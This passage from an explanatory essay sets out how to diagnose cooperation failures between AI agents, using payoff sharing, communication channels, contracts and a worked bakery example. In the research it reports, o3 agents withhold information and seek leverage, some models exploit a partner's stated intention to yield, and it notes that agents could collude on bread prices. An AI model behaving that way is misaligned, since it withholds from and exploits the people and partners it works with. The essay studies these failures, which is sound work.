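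An agent's written reasoning can help, but mainly when it suggests an uncooperative motive. Yadav and colleagues classified both o3 and o3-mini as uncooperative in their experiment, but 39% of o3's recorded thoughts mentioned withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with only 0.1% of o3-mini's.

### Preparing the test

A tester who has copies of both agents can rerun the negotiation many times in a simulation, changing one thing at a time. The log should record separately what each agent chose, what it told its partner and what took effect. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) describes an experiment, using a game like the Stag Hunt, in which software reversed both some agents' moves and the public reports of those moves. Average payoffs fell from nearly 4.0 to between 2.0 and 2.4 when the software affected many agents. Part of this drop came directly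 from the reversed moves, and the honest agents' own choices worsened much less than the outcomes did. Similarly, an order form that drops a digit could make an honest purchasing agent appear to be cutting back.

The tester should also check whether one agent can do the whole job alone. In CooperBench, pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only about 25% of tasks. That is around 50% below the rate for a single agent that added both features, so a lack of programming skill can't explain the gap.

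The table shows what theory predicts when a failure has a single cause.

| Setting | Mismatched actions | Dispute over terms | Temptation to cheat | Lack of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same payoff, no channel | Fails | Can fail | Succeeds | Fails |
| Same payoff, with a channel | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Own payoffs, with a channel | Succeeds | Can fail | Fails | Fails |
| Own payoffs, with a channel and a contract | Succeeds | Can fail | Succeeds | Fails |

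### Giving the agents the same payoff

If a failure persists when both agents have the same payoff, the likely causes are miscoordination and incompetence. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) compared separate and shared payoffs in a game where two copies of GPT-3.5 had to divide a few books, hats and balls that they valued differently. Each agent's score was X + λY, where X was the value of its own share to itself and Y was the value of its partner's share to the partner. Setting λ to 0 gave each agent its own payoff, and setting it to 1 gave both the same one.

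Before training, the agents reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games, whether their payoffs were separate or shared. Sharing payoffs removed the clash of interests but made no difference, which suggests that the agents lacked the ability to agree. They often submitted proposals that didn't fit together, or invented items. Liao and colleagues then trained the model repeatedly on its own better-scoring games, and agreement rose to 96.4% with separate payoffs and 91.0% with shared ones.

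After training, the two versions still differed in the quality of the deals. Outcomes were on the Pareto frontier in 90% of games with shared payoffs but only 46% of games with separate ones. Conflicting interests are a plausible reason for the gap, but the researchers trained a different model for each version, which could account for some of it. Incompetence can therefore hide a conflict until the agents are able to do the task.

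This step can be misleading. The new instructions may be harder to follow, as they apparently were for the untrained GPT-3.5, which broke the game's rules in 56% of games with shared payoffs and 14% with separate ones. Sharing payoffs can also turn a dispute over terms into a matching problem. In the Battle of the Sexes, giving each agent the total makes both venues worth 5, but without a communication channel the agents may still pick different ones. Adding a channel while the payoffs are still shared should solve this problem.

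Agents may also ignore a shared goal. Yadav and colleagues' agents already had one, so a tester who stopped at this step would have concluded that o3's teams had a coordination problem. But a small bonus for sharing information nearly tripled their output, from 34 tasks to 100, which suggests that o3 had been unwilling to share. Automating the requests supports this, though less clearly than the researchers suggest. The models still had to submit finished work themselves, and o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had all the information, so withholding can't explain all of the shortfall.

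Even stating the payoffs can change behaviour. When Cobben and colleagues added numbers to their Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, Claude Opus 4.5 went from cooperating in 98% of Prisoner's Dilemmas to cooperating in almost none. The tester should therefore keep the wording of the real task and state payoffs as numbers either in every version or in none.

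### Opening a channel

Next, the tester restores the agents' own payoffs and lets them exchange messages. If the failure disappears, the agents probably lacked information or reassurance. But this is only weak evidence against conflict, because talk has also raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both among people and in some language models. Increasing the reward for cheating can help distinguish these cases. If the bakeries' agents stop ordering in full when cutting back pays $900 instead of $700, they were facing a temptation that talk had only partly overcome.

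If messages don't help, the agents may be communicating badly. In CooperBench, a message channel reduced clashing edits but didn't raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues found that many messages were vague, late or inaccurate. One can check in the log whether useful information was missing or went to the wrong agent. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to work out what their partners know, found that when cooperative tasks failed, it was usually because a useful fact never reached the right partner. In tasks with mixed motives, agents also had to decide whether to share the fact. At least one model, Kimi-K2.5, did better on the hard mixed-motive tasks than on the cooperative ones, so a low success rate was not itself a sign of conflict.

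How an agent responds to a message can reveal more about a failure than whether the message helps. In one version of the Chicken scenarios, Cobben and colleagues told each side that the other intended to swerve. Many models responded by going straight, and crashes rose from 6% to 26%. Those models were taking advantage of the other side's stated intention to yield, which points to conflict.

### Adding a binding contract

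If the agents succeed only after the tester adds a contract, a temptation to cheat probably caused the original failure. But a contract also tells agents what to do. A contract that names Tuesday as the delivery day could solve a mismatch even if nobody enforces it. The tester should therefore also repeat the test with the same contract but no penalty.

A contract may fail because the agents didn't understand it. To check, the tester can ask each agent to work out what each action would earn it under the contract. Cobben and colleagues measured understanding separately from cooperation by asking models to identify the game. Grok 4.1 Fast was right 91% of the time, yet both sides cooperated in only 2% of its Prisoner's Dilemmas, so confusion is unlikely to explain the lack of cooperation. Llama 3.2 3B was right 11% of the time and cooperated in 77%, so cooperation doesn't show that a model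 understands its incentives.

The contract also has to bind both agents. The "contract" prompt in GT-HarmBench told each side only that the other had committed itself, and crashes in Chicken rose to 38%. Describing a remedy in a prompt is a weak substitute for applying it. The most successful prompt in the study described a trusted mediator and raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. But it recommended the best joint action to each side, so the models may just have been following advice.

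### The bakeries' results

For the shared-payoff runs, each purchasing agent's score is the two bakeries' combined savings. The contract requires an agent that cuts back to pay the other bakery $300. Cutting back alone then yields $400 instead of $700, which is less than the $500 from ordering in full. Suppose the tests produce these results:

| Setting | Successful joint orders in 100 runs |
|---|---|
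| Original negotiation | 10 |
| Same payoff, no channel | 50 |
| Same payoff, with a channel | 96 |
| Own payoffs, with a channel | 20 |
| Own payoffs, with a channel and a contract without a penalty | 22 |
| Own payoffs, with a channel and a contract with a penalty | 94 |

The rise from 10 to 50 successful orders with shared payoffs shows that the agents' separate interests matter. Half the orders still fail, and the log shows that the agents chose different days, which a channel fixes. When the agents have their own payoffs again, their days match but they cut back, so only 20 orders succeed. The unenforced contract changes that number by only 2 in 100 runs, which could easily be chance. With the penalty, 94 orders succeed.

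The bakeries therefore have both problems. If the tester had tried only a channel, they might have discarded it because the improvement, from 10 to 20, was small. With only a penalty, about half the orders would still have failed because the days didn't match.

A bakery that can't get a copy of the other bakery's agent could test its own agent against itself, but the results may not carry over. Cobben and colleagues estimated that pairs of different models reached the best joint outcome 13 percentage points less often than identical pairs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but 6 points more often in the Battle of the Sexes, where identical models each tend to choose the outcome they favour. More broadly, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that simplified negotiation games may not predict how agents behave in use, because their behaviour depends so much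 on context.

### Choosing before the cause is clear

The bakeries may have to choose a remedy before they can run these tests. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance the main problem is conflict and a 60% chance it is miscoordination. A channel is free, while a contract costs $600 to draft and monitor. If they try a channel and the problem is conflict, they lose their combined saving of $250 a week until they notice and switch. If they sign a contract that also names a delivery day and the problem is miscoordination, they waste $600.

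With a one-week trial, the expected loss is 0.4 × 250, or $100, if the bakeries try the channel first and 0.6 × 600, or $360, if they start with the contract, so they should try the channel first. But if they would need 12 weeks to notice that the channel wasn't working, its expected loss would be 0.4 × 3,000, or $1,200, and they should start with the contract. In general, if p is the probability of conflict, D the loss during a failed trial and K the cost of the contract, the channel should come first when pD is less than (1 − p)K.

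| Time needed to notice that the channel has failed | Savings lost if the problem is conflict | Try the channel first if the probability of conflict is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $250 | 71% |
| 4 weeks | $1,000 | 38% |
| 12 weeks | $3,000 | 17% |

A quick trial of the easier remedy, a communication channel, is therefore sensible even when conflict is more likely than not. It makes less sense when a single failure could be disastrous, as when two vehicles are about to collide. The trial also has to be reversible. If one bakery's agent reveals the highest price it would pay, closing the channel won't make the other agent forget it. A contract can sometimes be easier to reverse, for example if it covers only one order.

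The trial's result is also evidence of whether the problem is miscoordination or conflict. Suppose a channel would fix 80% of miscoordination problems and, because talk sometimes works in a dilemma, 30% of conflicts. If the channel fails, the probability of conflict rises from 40% to 70%, which is (0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). If it succeeds, the probability falls to 20%, and the bakeries should then keep checking that both agents order in full, especially when flour becomes cheaper elsewhere.

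### Using both remedies at once

The bakeries could open a channel and sign a contract without first working out which remedy they need. This makes sense if both problems are likely, if both remedies are cheap, or if a failure would cost far more than an unnecessary contract. Yadav and colleagues found that explicit instructions raised o3's output by 83% and a bonus for sharing raised it by 191%. GPT-5-mini, which they also classified as withholding information, gained 99% from the instructions and 75% from the bonus. They didn't test the two remedies together, but an owner of either model would have good reason to try both without a firm diagnosis.

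Combining remedies can't settle a dispute over terms. If one bakery prefers Tuesday and the other Thursday, they can discuss and enforce either day, but they still have to pick one. Adding remedies also gives weaker agents more to misunderstand. A communication channel that helps the bakeries match delivery days could also help them collude on the price of bread.

If the bakeries start with both remedies, they may also pay for a contract they don't need. They can test this by removing the penalty from a few small orders. If their agents cut back on those orders, the penalty helps prevent that. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the agents may be behaving well only to keep the larger deals.
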